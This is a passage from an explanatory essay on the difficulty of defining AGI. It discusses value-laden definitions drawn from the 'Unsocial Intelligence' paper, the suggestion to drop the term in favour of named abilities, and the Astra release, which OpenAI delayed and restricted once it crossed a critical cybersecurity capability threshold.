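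The experience with self-driving cars suggests that levels won't end the arguments. The driving levels are well established, but LeCun and his critics still disagreed about whether level 5 was the right thing to ask for. People can also treat reaching a level as a yes-or-no verdict. Forrester's first stage comes with many qualifications, but the headline is that AGI has arrived.

### Whether the choice rests on values

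*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that values determine which definition to use if evidence can't. The paper calls intelligence a "thick" concept, which means that it both describes and evaluates. Calling people healthy, for example, describes their bodies and also says that they are in a good state. Similarly, calling behavior intelligent involves a judgment about which behavior is desirable.

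They find such judgments throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, which also treats making money as the ability that matters. Wozniak's coffee test requires physical skill, which Morris and colleagues exclude without explaining why. Morris and colleagues set out to provide a neutral common language, but they also want tests to include things people value besides money, which isn't a neutral choice.

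In September 2026, Rebecca Johnson made a similar complaint about the charter. She said that it leaves out care, ethical judgment and democratic reasoning, and that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

This seems right about the choice of definition, but the verdict isn't therefore a matter of taste. Doctors may disagree about whether mild shyness is a health problem, but they agree that a broken leg is one. Once people have settled on a definition and a test, whether Astra passes is a question of fact. Values also explain only part of the disagreement. Two people who both care mainly about jobs could still differ over whether learning speed or current skill better predicts which jobs AI will take.

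Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. That makes good sense for a legal definition, which affects people who have no say in what AI companies write. It is less useful to a researcher who needs a definition for one experiment and can simply state it.

### Dropping the term

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. If he is right, people could stop using the term and name the abilities they mean. They could say, for example, that Astra plays short unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people who finish them, if its harness preserves its reasoning. That claim is much easier to check than the claim that AGI has arrived.

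The launch of Astra is the best argument for this. OpenAI had written down a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model to reach it. OpenAI delayed the release to add safeguards and restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of trusted partners. Brockman's statement about AGI had no comparable effect. The cybersecurity threshold is also somewhat vague, since "well-protected" has no exact meaning, but it was clear enough for OpenAI to act on.

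A list of tested abilities gives little evidence of how a system will do on untested tasks. People often ask whether a system is general because they are about to give it a job that isn't on any list. Even if they drop the word "AGI", they still have to estimate how well success on known tasks will carry over to that job.
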